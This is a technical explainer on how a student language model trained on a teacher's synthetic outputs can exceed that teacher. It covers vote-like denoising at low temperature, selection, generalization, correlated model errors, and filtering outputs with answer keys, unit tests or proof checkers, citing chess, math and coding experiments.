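# Training a property that the data-generating model lacks

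## What does it mean for a student to exceed the model that made its data?

Developers often train one language model, the student, on data that another model, the teacher, wrote or labeled. Suppose a teacher solves 30 of 100 programming problems. A developer has it write solutions to several thousand other problems, trains a student on those solutions, and finds that the student solves 38 of the original 100. The student has exceeded its teacher at the skill the data was meant to teach.

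Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, report a case in which a student exceeded the model that made its data. They started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that solved 34.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each. The model wrote one solution to each of roughly 10,000 other problems. The researchers removed empty answers and one-line stubs but did not check whether the solutions worked. They then trained a copy of the model on the remaining solutions, and the copy solved 41.5% of the benchmark problems with one attempt at each. The original model needed five attempts per problem to reach 41.0%.

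In that experiment, the teacher and student started as the same model, which is common. In other cases, the student is smaller or larger than the teacher. A weak teacher is one that is less capable than its student.

Training data made by a model is called synthetic data. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies the term to any training signal that an automated pipeline produces, including text, preferences and test results, and notes that "synthetic" does not mean "fake". Ground truth, by contrast, is the correct answer or standard, regardless of what the teacher outputs.

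A student can learn from synthetic data in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning makes the student more likely to produce the example responses by maximising the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the log-probability that a student with parameters $\theta$ gives to an example response $y$ for a prompt $x$. The formula does not depend on whether $y is right or who wrote it. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the student favour the chosen one.

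Training a student model on a teacher's outputs is usually called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, and notes that AI companies routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models. In ordinary distillation, nobody expects the student to outperform the teacher.

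### Exceeding as a higher average score

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, supply a formal definition. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for giving output $y$ to input $x$. The score of a model $f$ is its average reward over a test distribution $p_{\text{test}}$:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]$$

A student exceeds its teacher when $R(\text{student}) > R(\text{teacher})$, where $R$ is a model's average score $r$. If $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $R$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly. For a target property such as honesty, $r$ has to be some other measurement, and the claim that the student exceeds its teacher is only as reliable as that measurement.

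A student can exceed its teacher on average and still do worse on some tasks. In *ChartVerse*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a 30-billion-parameter teacher to train an 8-billion-parameter student to answer questions about charts. The student averaged 64.1 over seven benchmarks, and the teacher averaged 62.9. The student led on five, tied on one and trailed by one point on the other. It had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so the teacher's text may not account for the whole margin. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) makes the general point by splitting the inputs into those where the student does at least as well as the teacher and those where it does worse. The student does better overall when its advantage on the first group outweighs its deficit on the second.

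A student can also improve greatly without exceeding its teacher. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a student began at 13.7 on CL-bench, a benchmark of learning from supplied context. Fine-tuning on answers from a teacher that scored 23.9 raised the student's score to 22.8, and further reinforcement learning raised it to 24.6, above the teacher's. In the same experiment, the strongest teacher, at 27.0, produced the weakest student, at 19.7, which casts doubt on the idea that better teachers make better students.

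### Three benchmarks

With several teachers, "better than the teacher" can mean three things. The student might beat the labels it learned from, which may blend all the teachers' answers. It might beat the best single teacher. Or it might match a student of the same kind that learned from ground truth. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that none of these implies another.

Their setting is simple enough to follow by hand. Scores are squared errors, so lower is better, and the student is a linear model that fits its labels as closely as it can. Some of the error in the labels has a shape that the student can reproduce, and the student inherits that part in full. The rest has a shape that the student cannot fit, so the student filters it out. The student also has a shortfall of its own, $A$, which would remain even if every label were correct. Two sums follow:

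$$\text{error of the labels} = \text{inherited} + \text{filtered}$$

$$\text{error of the student} = A + \text{inherited}$$

The student therefore beats its labels exactly when the filtered error is larger than $A$. It beats the best single teacher when $A$ plus the inherited error is smaller than that teacher's error, and it matches the ground-truth student only if it inherits no error. The numbers below are invented to fit these formulas. They all use $A = 2$, which is the error a student trained on ground truth would have.

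| Inherited | Filtered | Labels' error | Best single teacher's error | Student's error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | Beats its labels, loses to the best teacher |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | Beats the best teacher, loses to its labels |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Matches the ground-truth student, loses to its only teacher |

The second row can occur because blending the teachers partly cancels their errors, which makes the blend better than any single teacher. The last row is the familiar case where the teacher is good but the student is too limited to match it, so even perfect labels would not have helped. Real neural networks are not linear, but a few counterexamples are enough to show that the three claims need separate evidence.

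The ground-truth benchmark is usually the hardest to meet, but students sometimes meet it. In simulations, *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) found that a student trained on synthetic data did as well as one trained on clean data when a perfect check had selected the synthetic examples. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger student learns only from a weaker teacher's labels, commonly reports the share of the performance gap between the teacher and the ground-truth student that this training closes.

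### Lacking a property, or showing it only with help

A teacher that fails a test may lack the ability being tested, or may have it but show it only under favourable conditions, such as when given a hint, a special prompt, access to the answer or many attempts.

Repeated attempts are the easiest of these to quantify. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then, as *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sets out, it solves the problem at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

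$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability $p = 0.02$, twelve attempts will all fail about 78% of the time, which looks like inability. A hundred attempts will produce at least one success about 87% of the time. Qu (2026) observes in *Primitives and Paths* that no finite number of failures proves that $p$ is zero. For a language model, it rarely is exactly zero. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can produce within a realistic budget of sampling and search. They call training elicitation if it makes such behaviour more reliable, and creation if it brings new behaviour within that budget.

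Access to the answer can make a much larger difference. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, collected mathematics problems that a model had failed in all twelve attempts. Their 8-billion-parameter model had 35 such problems, and it again solved none of them on fresh attempts. Its success rate rose to 58.6% with a worked solution in the prompt, but only to 1.4% with a worked solution to some other problem, so the gain came from the content of the right solution. It is less clear how much ability this revealed. Across the three model sizes in the study, a third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the supplied text, and fewer than half were self-contained derivations.

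Developers exploit this gap by giving the teacher extra information. *MatVerse* (2026), which describes a materials-science model, gives a teacher the verified final answer to a problem and asks it to write out the steps. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. If the problem is to find the derivative of $3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$, the student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees a worked solution that ends in 14. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, in the hope that the student will later solve problems without seeing a solution.

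A student can improve for reasons other than the extra information its teacher was given. Qiu and Agarwal tested training students with a teacher that is shown the worked solution, and found that the teacher recognised only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty partial solutions they gave it. Teachers that saw only the problem often trained students as well or better. The largest gains came when the teacher ran in a mode that writes out a long chain of reasoning and the student ran without it. Apparently the reasoning mode produced the gains and the worked solution added little.

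A model may have all the parts of a skill but be unable to combine them. For example, it may compute $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ reliably but fail at $f(g(x))$. In experiments with three small language models, Qu found that reinforcement learning could fail to teach such combinations, because a model that never produces a complete solution never earns a reward. A modest number of worked combinations made occasional success possible, and reinforcement learning then improved performance substantially. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) suggests that how learning proceeds can help distinguish a model that knows the components from one that does not. If the model already knows them, the amount of general information it gains falls with each further example, whereas a model that must learn the concepts from scratch gains more from each example as the ability forms.

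A student may beat its teacher's unaided score and still score well below the same teacher when the teacher can see the answer. Any claim that a student exceeded its teacher should therefore include the conditions under which the teacher was tested.

### The argument for a ceiling

Many practitioners expect a student to be no more capable than its teacher. *SERA* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes the student as "largely bounded by the teacher's capability". The intuition is that a copy cannot contain more than its original. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares sampling from a trained model to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but not resolution. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that a student that exactly reproduces its teachers' average behaviour cannot beat the best teacher.

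Information theory has a general version, the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be the truth about the task, $D$ the training data and $Z$ the trained student, and let $I(X;Z)$ measure how much $Z$ reveals about $X$. If the student learns about $X$ only through $D$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D).$$

When a model trains on its own outputs with no outside information, each generation can have at most as much information about the task as the one before. Li, Sun and Deng saw something like this in a judge model, which inferred from a conversation what a good reply would be, then graded the actual reply. They trained each version on the previous version's verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer in every round and ended up rejecting nearly all of them.

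The inequality is a theorem, so the only question is whether its assumptions fit the training in hand. Often they do not, because something besides the teacher's data carries information about the task. Li, Sun and Deng call this an external signal, $S$, and the bound becomes

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D).$$

The added term is the information about the task that $S$ provides and the data does not. A unit test can supply this information, and so can the student's own earlier training if it covered material that the teacher's did not. The added information raises the ceiling on the student's performance but does not remove it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), models retrained repeatedly on checked data improved at first, then converged on what the check encoded, including its biases.

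The bound also limits information, which is different from a score. A model that answers every true-or-false question wrongly scores 0%, but its answers contain as much information as a perfect model's, so a student that learned to reverse them would score 100%. The copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct whose score rose from 34.0% to 41.5% is a less extreme example. Zhang, Bai and colleagues conclude that the original already had capability that its ordinary sampling settings did not bring out.

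Finally, the inequality ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of a game and a learning algorithm, without any human games. By the classical measures, the trained network contains almost no information beyond those short descriptions. That would be fair for an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out good play directly from the rules. Any real learner has limited computing power, so it can benefit from the results of a long computation.

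### Where the surplus can come from

When the teacher's errors differ from one output to the next, they can cancel, so the student learns the answer they scatter around. An outside check can remove bad outputs before training. A developer can also produce the answer before the question, as Liu and colleagues did when they computed an answer from a chart's code and then had a model write the question. An external store of facts can supply what the teacher does not know. The student can also learn from contrasts between outputs, even when the outputs are poor. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) found that rejected responses from smaller models trained stronger students than the students' own rejected responses did. The student may also already have the missing knowledge from its own earlier training.

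## How can imitation alone beat every source it imitates?

Zhang and colleagues use the word "transcendence" for a student that outscores every one of its teachers. Their proof that a perfect copy of the teachers' average behaviour cannot do this takes only a few lines. Suppose that $k$ teachers, $f_1$ to $f_k$, answer the same kinds of question, and that each training example comes from one of them at random. Give the student unlimited data and the ability to learn any pattern. It will learn the mixture of the teachers' answers:

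$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

A model's score is an average of rewards, so the mixture's score is the average of the teachers' scores:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

This is Proposition 1 in the paper. More training would not help, because the student is already a perfect copy, but changing how it picks its answers after training can help.

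### From an average to a vote

A language model gives every possible answer a probability and normally picks one at random in those proportions. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, changes the proportions. In its usual form it raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\bar f_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{\bar f(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} \bar f(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

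At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the student always gives its most probable answer, which is the answer that was most common among its teachers. In effect it reports the winner of a vote. (Zhang and colleagues write the formula slightly differently, but it has the same limit.)

Suppose 20% of the teachers answer a question correctly and the other 80% are spread evenly over twenty wrong answers, with 4% on each. The right answer is five times as common as any wrong one, so lowering the temperature favours it. Now suppose 30% of the teachers share one misconception, 20% are right, and the remaining 50% are spread evenly over twenty other wrong answers. The teachers are right as often as before, but lowering the temperature now favours the misconception.

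| Temperature | Right answer, errors scattered | Right answer, one error shared | The shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 16% | 83% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the second case a moderate reduction in temperature helps a little, because it removes the scattered errors first. Any further reduction hurts.

Proposition 2 in the same paper shows that a student sampled at a low enough temperature beats its best teacher if and only if always giving the most common answer would beat that teacher. This requires the right answer to be more common than any other answer on enough questions, but it does not need a majority.

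The study of elections has a matching result. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a large jury will almost certainly reach the right verdict by majority vote if each juror is independently more likely than not to be right. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended this to votes among many options, where each voter may be right far less than half the time. If the right option is each voter's most likely choice, its chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of voters grows, though this can take many voters. With five options and a 30% chance of a correct vote, against 20% for the strongest wrong options, the right one wins outright 36% of the time with 11 voters and 98% of the time with 301. If the chances are 21% and 20%, it wins outright only 31% of the time even with 301 voters. Training data is also finite, so a narrow lead for the right answer may never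 show up in it.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that two simple kinds of teaching meet the condition. The first has a single teacher who usually knows the answer but sometimes picks at random. Even if 90% of the answers were random, the right answer would still be the most common, because the random picks are spread over all the options. The second has several teachers, each perfect in one subject and guessing at random in the rest. On any question, the teacher who knows the subject makes the right answer more likely than any other, because the other teachers' guesses are spread over all the options.

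### The chess models

Chess is convenient for testing this because players have ratings. Zhang and colleagues took about a billion human games played in 2023 on lichess.org, a free chess site, and made three training sets limited to games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They trained a 50-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on each set. The models learned to predict the text of game records one character at a time, without being given the board position or the rules. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

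At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. At temperatures near 1, they played no better than the players they had learned from, as Proposition 1 predicts. The third model did not surpass the 1500-rated players it had learned from at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The researchers used Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning to compare the 1000 model's low-temperature moves with those it would have made at temperature 1. The average gain was only 2.15 percentage points per move, but in some positions it was above 5. This fits how weak players lose, which is by playing sensibly for a while and then blundering. Different players blunder in different ways, so any one blunder rarely gets the most votes.

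Each version of Maia, an earlier family of chess programs, also plays above the level of the players it imitates, according to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. The article compares the weakest version, which learned from more than 10 million games between players rated around 1100, to "a committee of 1100-rated players". Lichess shows that version with a rating of 1510 in one rapid game.

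Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. They measured how widely players' moves varied in common positions and found the most variation in the 1000 set and the least in the 1500 set. On their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Stronger players' remaining errors would then come from gaps in understanding that many of them share.

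That is plausible, but three datasets are limited evidence, and diversity fell as skill rose, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The measurement also covers only positions that recur often, mainly openings and endgames. Another explanation is that 1500 may be roughly the highest rating a small model can reach without being given the board position, since the three models were the same size and the first two levelled off at about the same rating. A simpler simulation in the same paper gives clearer support for diversity. Five artificial teachers each used a randomly distorted copy of the correct rule to sort points into ten classes. The student beat the best teacher when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

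### Teachers who know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls this cancelling of errors denoising, and separates it from selection and generalization, two other ways to beat every teacher. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) made similar distinctions, calling them noise, specialization and interpolation.

To study the three separately, Abreu and colleagues needed simulated experts whose every error they knew. They built a knowledge graph, a store of facts in the form (head, relation, tail), with about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. They invented all the names so that no model could already have been trained on the facts. Each expert had its own copy of the graph, with some facts made false by swapping one entity for another of the same type, such as one country for another. The experts wrote short paragraphs from their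 copies. The researchers trained a language model on these paragraphs, then tested whether it could complete facts from the true graph.

In the denoising experiment, each expert had 20% of the facts right. With 100 experts, the student completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

The number of experts matters because an expert who is wrong about a fact repeats the same error every time it writes about it, so more text from that expert adds no new votes. With five experts, each right 20% of the time, the chance that at least two are right about a given fact is only about 26%, so the right answer rarely stands out. With 100 experts, about 20 are right and the rest disagree with one another, so the right answer does stand out.

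Selection works differently. Proposition 1 assumes that every teacher is equally likely to have written about every question, and real authors are not like that, since lawyers write more about law. Let $g(a \mid x)$ be the probability that a text about $x$ came from teacher $a$, and let $r_x(f_a)$ be that teacher's expected reward on $x$. With two teachers, $a$ and $b$, a student sampled at temperature 1 can beat both only if

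$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0.$$

Each teacher must tend to write more where it is better. Suppose $a$ is right about law 90% of the time and about chemistry 30% of the time, and $b$ is the reverse. On a test with equal parts of each, both score 60%. If they write equally about both subjects, their student also scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in its stronger subject, the student scores 78%, without any adjustment to temperature.

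The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If $a$ is as good as $b$ at chemistry and far better at law, then any text by $b$ about law makes the student worse than $a$, even when $a$ writes most of the law text.

Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing the graph into 5,000 areas of expertise. Even when each expert knew just 1% of the graph, the student reached nearly perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. The experiment does not quite test the paper's claim that selection is the remedy when non-experts share a misconception. As described, the procedure still drew each expert's false facts separately, so experts who didn't know a fact would mostly have disagreed with one another about it. If they had all held the same false belief, the outcome would depend on how much they wrote. For example, if each of them wrote about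 the fact a fifth as often as an expert who knew it, the false belief would win the vote when they outnumbered the knowledgeable experts by more than five to one.

Cunningham suggests that selection works in reverse for subjects like conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where the people who write the most know the least. He notes that GPT-4, when asked about people born under Virgo, simply listed their supposed traits.

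#### Facts that no teacher knows

Denoising and selection can only return answers that some teacher already gives. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this about their chess models, saying that the results show that errors cancel but offer no evidence of solutions beyond a human expert. Under Cunningham's strictest benchmark, a student must do better than whichever source is best on each question. For questions with a single right answer, a vote can at most tie with that source.

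Generalization would go further by combining what different experts know. One expert might know who wrote an invented film, and another which award that writer won. Neither can name the award won by the film's writer, which is a two-hop fact. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert knowledge of a single area, with no false beliefs, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 6 million paragraphs from these experts. To teach the format, they added 80,000 two-hop facts that each lay within one expert's area. They then tested the model on two-hop facts that crossed between areas.

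The student got 34% of these right. A baseline that relied on shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer for the second relation, got 20%. The student had learned the single facts almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in combining them. Rewording the paragraphs in several ways raised its score to 37%. Training it to write down the intermediate step (here, the name of the film's writer) raised the score to over 60%. The paper points out that writing down this step turns generalization back into selection, because each half is a fact that some expert knows.

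Abreu and colleagues also offer a theory of when a student should learn to combine facts. Memorizing two-hop answers takes one entry per example, while combining facts takes one entry per single fact plus a fixed overhead. A learner biased toward the simplest solution should therefore start combining once the two-hop examples outnumber the single facts by more than the overhead. The training data had 80,000 two-hop examples and about 54,500 single facts, so the condition held unless the overhead was large. The student still failed on two thirds of the questions, so real training evidently finds the simplest solution less readily than the theory requires.

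### One model as the whole crowd

Most synthetic data comes from one model or a few similar ones. A developer can draw many statistically independent samples from a single model, but they all come from the same distribution, so a vote over them picks the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. A developer can also lower the model's temperature, which is not possible with a human chess player. A student that has only denoised a model's answers may beat that model at its ordinary settings but only match it at a low temperature, or only match a vote over its samples.

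Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how scattered one model's errors are by the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. This chance is 5% in the example of the twenty scattered errors and about 16% with the shared misconception. For two Qwen3 models tested on five benchmarks, it ranged from 10% to 77%. The highest figures came from multiple-choice tests, where there are few possible wrong answers, but the range was still 30% to 51% on the open-ended problems of MATH-500. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, their wrong answers matched more often on every benchmark.

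So real errors are often more concentrated than in the example where voting fails. Voting still works much of the time because these models are right far more than 20% of the time. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples gave about a quarter fewer errors than using a single sample.

Voting works less well on harder questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. But average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. On most questions only a minority of the samples were correct, so voting could lower accuracy only a little, while on a few questions it raised accuracy by as much as 70 percentage points.

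Using several models is the obvious remedy, but two studies seem to disagree about how often models share errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in all of fifteen samples. These errors did not become rarer in larger models, but they were often specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found much more agreement. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more.

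Kim and colleagues looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of a larger set that includes questions the second model answered correctly. A second model can therefore correct many of the first one's errors, but when both are wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer.

A vote among models can score below the best single model when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen was right, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average.

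The effect on numerical answers is easy to calculate. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, averaging their forecasts multiplies the expected squared error by

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}.$$

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models removes about 15% of the squared error, and averaging any number removes at most 23%. At a correlation of 0.2, averaging three forecasters removes 53%.

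### Training on the vote

A developer can also train a model on its own votes, by rewarding it for agreeing with the most common of its sampled answers. In one earlier experiment, this raised the accuracy of a mathematics model's majority answer from 66.4% to 85.2%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) sets out to explain this gain, which is surprising because such training should only make the model more likely to give the answers it already gives most often.

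Their explanation is that errors can cancel between questions as well as within one. A training step adds up adjustments from many questions and applies the sum to the whole model. In the models they measured, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The correct parts of the adjustments tend to point the same way and accumulate, while the errors mostly cancel if they point in unrelated directions. In one model's first training batch of 256 questions, 76 had a wrong majority answer. The step computed from the whole batch still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of those 76, because the adjustments from other questions outweighed those from the wrong labels.

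Their formula for the remaining error resembles the worked example with the misconception. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions with wrong labels, and let $s_e$ and $s_g$ be the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct adjustments. Let $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how far each of these points in a common direction across questions. As the batch grows, the misdirected part of the step, relative to the correct step, approaches

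$$\varepsilon \,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}.$$

If the errors have no common direction, $\rho_e$ and the limit are both zero, however many labels are wrong. Increasing the batch size cannot remove a common direction. Wilson and colleagues found that reversing 30% of the correct rewards at random did not change the direction of training, but that the direction was lost when they reversed the same share by a fixed rule based on response length.

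The errors in the majority votes were about as unrelated as random errors, which explains why the method worked on these models and mathematics problems. Training on the true answers still worked better. Wilson and colleagues also expect the method to fail on widely held misconceptions, and when training repeats the same questions until the errors build up. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rewarding a wrong majority answer increases its majority in the next round of samples. Wrong majorities are also much more common on harder questions.

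## How does checking a teacher's output raise the student above the teacher?

Voting selects the answer a teacher gives most often, so it discards correct answers that the teacher gives rarely. But if the teacher solves a problem in two attempts out of a hundred, a reliable check keeps those two solutions and discards the other ninety-eight attempts.

In the standard procedure, known as filtering or rejection sampling, a developer samples many solutions to each problem from a teacher, checks each one, and trains a student on those that pass. The check might compare final answers with an answer key, run programs against unit tests, or verify a formal proof with a proof checker. The student can then become the teacher for another round.

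How clean the resulting data is depends on three numbers. Let $a$ be the teacher's accuracy, $t$ the share of right outputs that the check accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Then the share of the accepted data that is correct is

$$c = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}.$$

Suppose a teacher is right 30% of the time, and a check accepts 95% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones. Accepted right answers then make up 28.5% of all outputs and accepted wrong answers 3.5%, so 89% of the accepted data is correct. If the check accepts 40% of wrong answers instead, that figure falls to about 50%. The table also includes a harder set of problems, which the teacher solves only 2% of the time.

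| Teacher's accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Outputs kept | Kept data that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 32% | 89% |
| 30% | 40% | 57% | 50% |
| 2% | 5% | 7% | 28% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 2% | 95% |

The same check can therefore work well on easy problems and fail on hard ones. Rejecting right answers does much less harm than accepting wrong ones. If the first check accepted only half of the right answers, 81% of the kept data would still be correct, and the developer could replace the rejected answers by sampling more.

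With a perfect check, all the training examples are right, even on problems the teacher usually gets wrong. The student no longer copies the teacher's average behaviour, so the proof that a perfect copy cannot beat its best teacher does not apply. The student will also improve on new problems only if the features that distinguish the accepted solutions, such as writing out each step, carry over to those problems.

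Even a perfect check can only select from what the teacher produces. A problem the teacher never solves contributes nothing, and one it solves 90% of the time contributes 45 times as many accepted solutions as one it solves 2% of the time. Developers often limit how many solutions they keep per problem so that easy problems don't dominate the data.

### From STaR to cheaper teachers

Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) in 2022, and it set the pattern for reasoning problems. A model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the developer keeps the attempts that reach the right final answer. Where the model fails, the developer gives it the answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. The developer trains the original model on the accepted reasoning, uses the improved model to write a new batch, and then trains the original model again on the accepted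 reasoning from that batch.

*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version, without the supplied answers and with each round starting from the previous round's model. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, generated ten solutions to each training problem in the grade-school mathematics dataset GSM8K. The researchers removed solutions with wrong final answers, kept at most one per problem, and trained the model on 2,000 of them. Each round's data replaced the previous round's, so a growing dataset could not explain the gains. The table shows results on 500 test problems.

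| Training data for Gemma-2-2B | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| 2,000 of its own solutions, unchecked | 45.1% | 71.6% |
| 2,000 human-written solutions | 45.5% | 83.0% |
| 2,000 of its own solutions, checked | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| The same after four rounds | 57.6% | 83.2% |

Training on unchecked data raised the one-attempt score by about three points, perhaps because the model learned the exact answer format that the scoring required. Checking added another seven points in the first round. The model also improved more from training on its own checked solutions than on human-written ones. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 78.6% to 91.5% after a single round, so the method is not limited to weak models.

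A developer with a fixed budget must also choose between a few solutions from a strong teacher and many from a weak one. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compared the two at equal computing cost. The cost of generating text is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a model with $P_{\text{weak}}$ parameters can write

$$\frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}$$

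solutions for every one from a model with $P_{\text{strong}}$ parameters. Gemma2-9B could write three for each one from Gemma2-27B. With three attempts per problem against one, the smaller model solved 11 percentage points more of the training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. With thirty attempts against ten, it still solved 6 points more. It also produced about twice as many different correct solutions per problem.

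The researchers kept the solutions with correct final answers and trained three models on them. All three did better on MATH with the smaller model's data. Surprisingly, even Gemma2-27B improved more from the 9-billion-parameter model's checked solutions than from its own. The relative gain was 5.8% at the lower budget and 4.3% at the higher one, which is two or three percentage points at accuracies in the forties. Gemma2-27B was the more capable of the two models to begin with, so it was expected to outperform its teacher.

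The weaker teacher's advantage came from making more attempts. When both teachers wrote the same number of solutions, the stronger one's data trained better students. The advantage also depended on checking solutions against an answer key. Without the key, more than 65% of the solutions from both Gemma teachers were wrong. Using a language model as a judge reduced this to about 25%, but the stronger teacher's data was then slightly better. With two Gemini models, however, the cheaper teacher's data was better even without an answer key, so the quality of the weak teacher matters too.

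Checking solutions against an answer key tests only the final answer, so bad reasoning passes if it ends in the right one. Bansal and colleagues read 50 accepted solutions from each Gemma teacher and found flawed reasoning more often in those from the smaller, weaker model, by 7 percentage points on MATH and 2 on GSM8K. Seven points is three or four solutions out of 50, though an automated review of 500 showed a similar pattern. The students did not seem to inherit the difference, since those trained on the weaker teacher's data reached right answers through wrong reasoning about as often as those trained on the stronger teacher's. Perhaps the flaws varied enough to cancel out, as blunders do in the chess models. However, Gemini-1.5-Pro judged the students' reasoning and may have missed subtle errors in both groups.

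### A stronger teacher under the same proof checker

Even if a check removes every error, the choice of teacher can affect more than cost, as *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows. The tool Verus checks mathematical proofs about programs written in Rust, a language common in operating systems and storage software. A programmer states what a function must do and adds hints, and Verus either confirms that the function does this for every permitted input or reports an error.

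The student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, learned from two sets of proofs that had passed Verus. The first contained 6.9 million short, mostly simple programs written by fine-tuned versions of a Llama model. The second contained 4,557 examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 working as a coding agent, including its reasoning and its responses to error messages. The researchers then repeated the training on the second set with examples from a weaker teacher, o4-mini. The test was 560 proof tasks from real systems, and a model passed a task if any of 100 attempts succeeded.

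| Teacher for the second set | Teacher's own score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 39% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 15% |
| None (first set only) | – | 15% |

The weaker teacher's proofs were just as valid, but they added nothing to what the student could already do. A weak teacher passes the checker less often and mostly on easier tasks, so its data contains fewer examples of the hard steps. The researchers also found the logs from Sonnet models particularly informative about how to repair a failed proof. The comparison does not separate the effects of the number of examples, their difficulty, and the quality of the reasoning in them.

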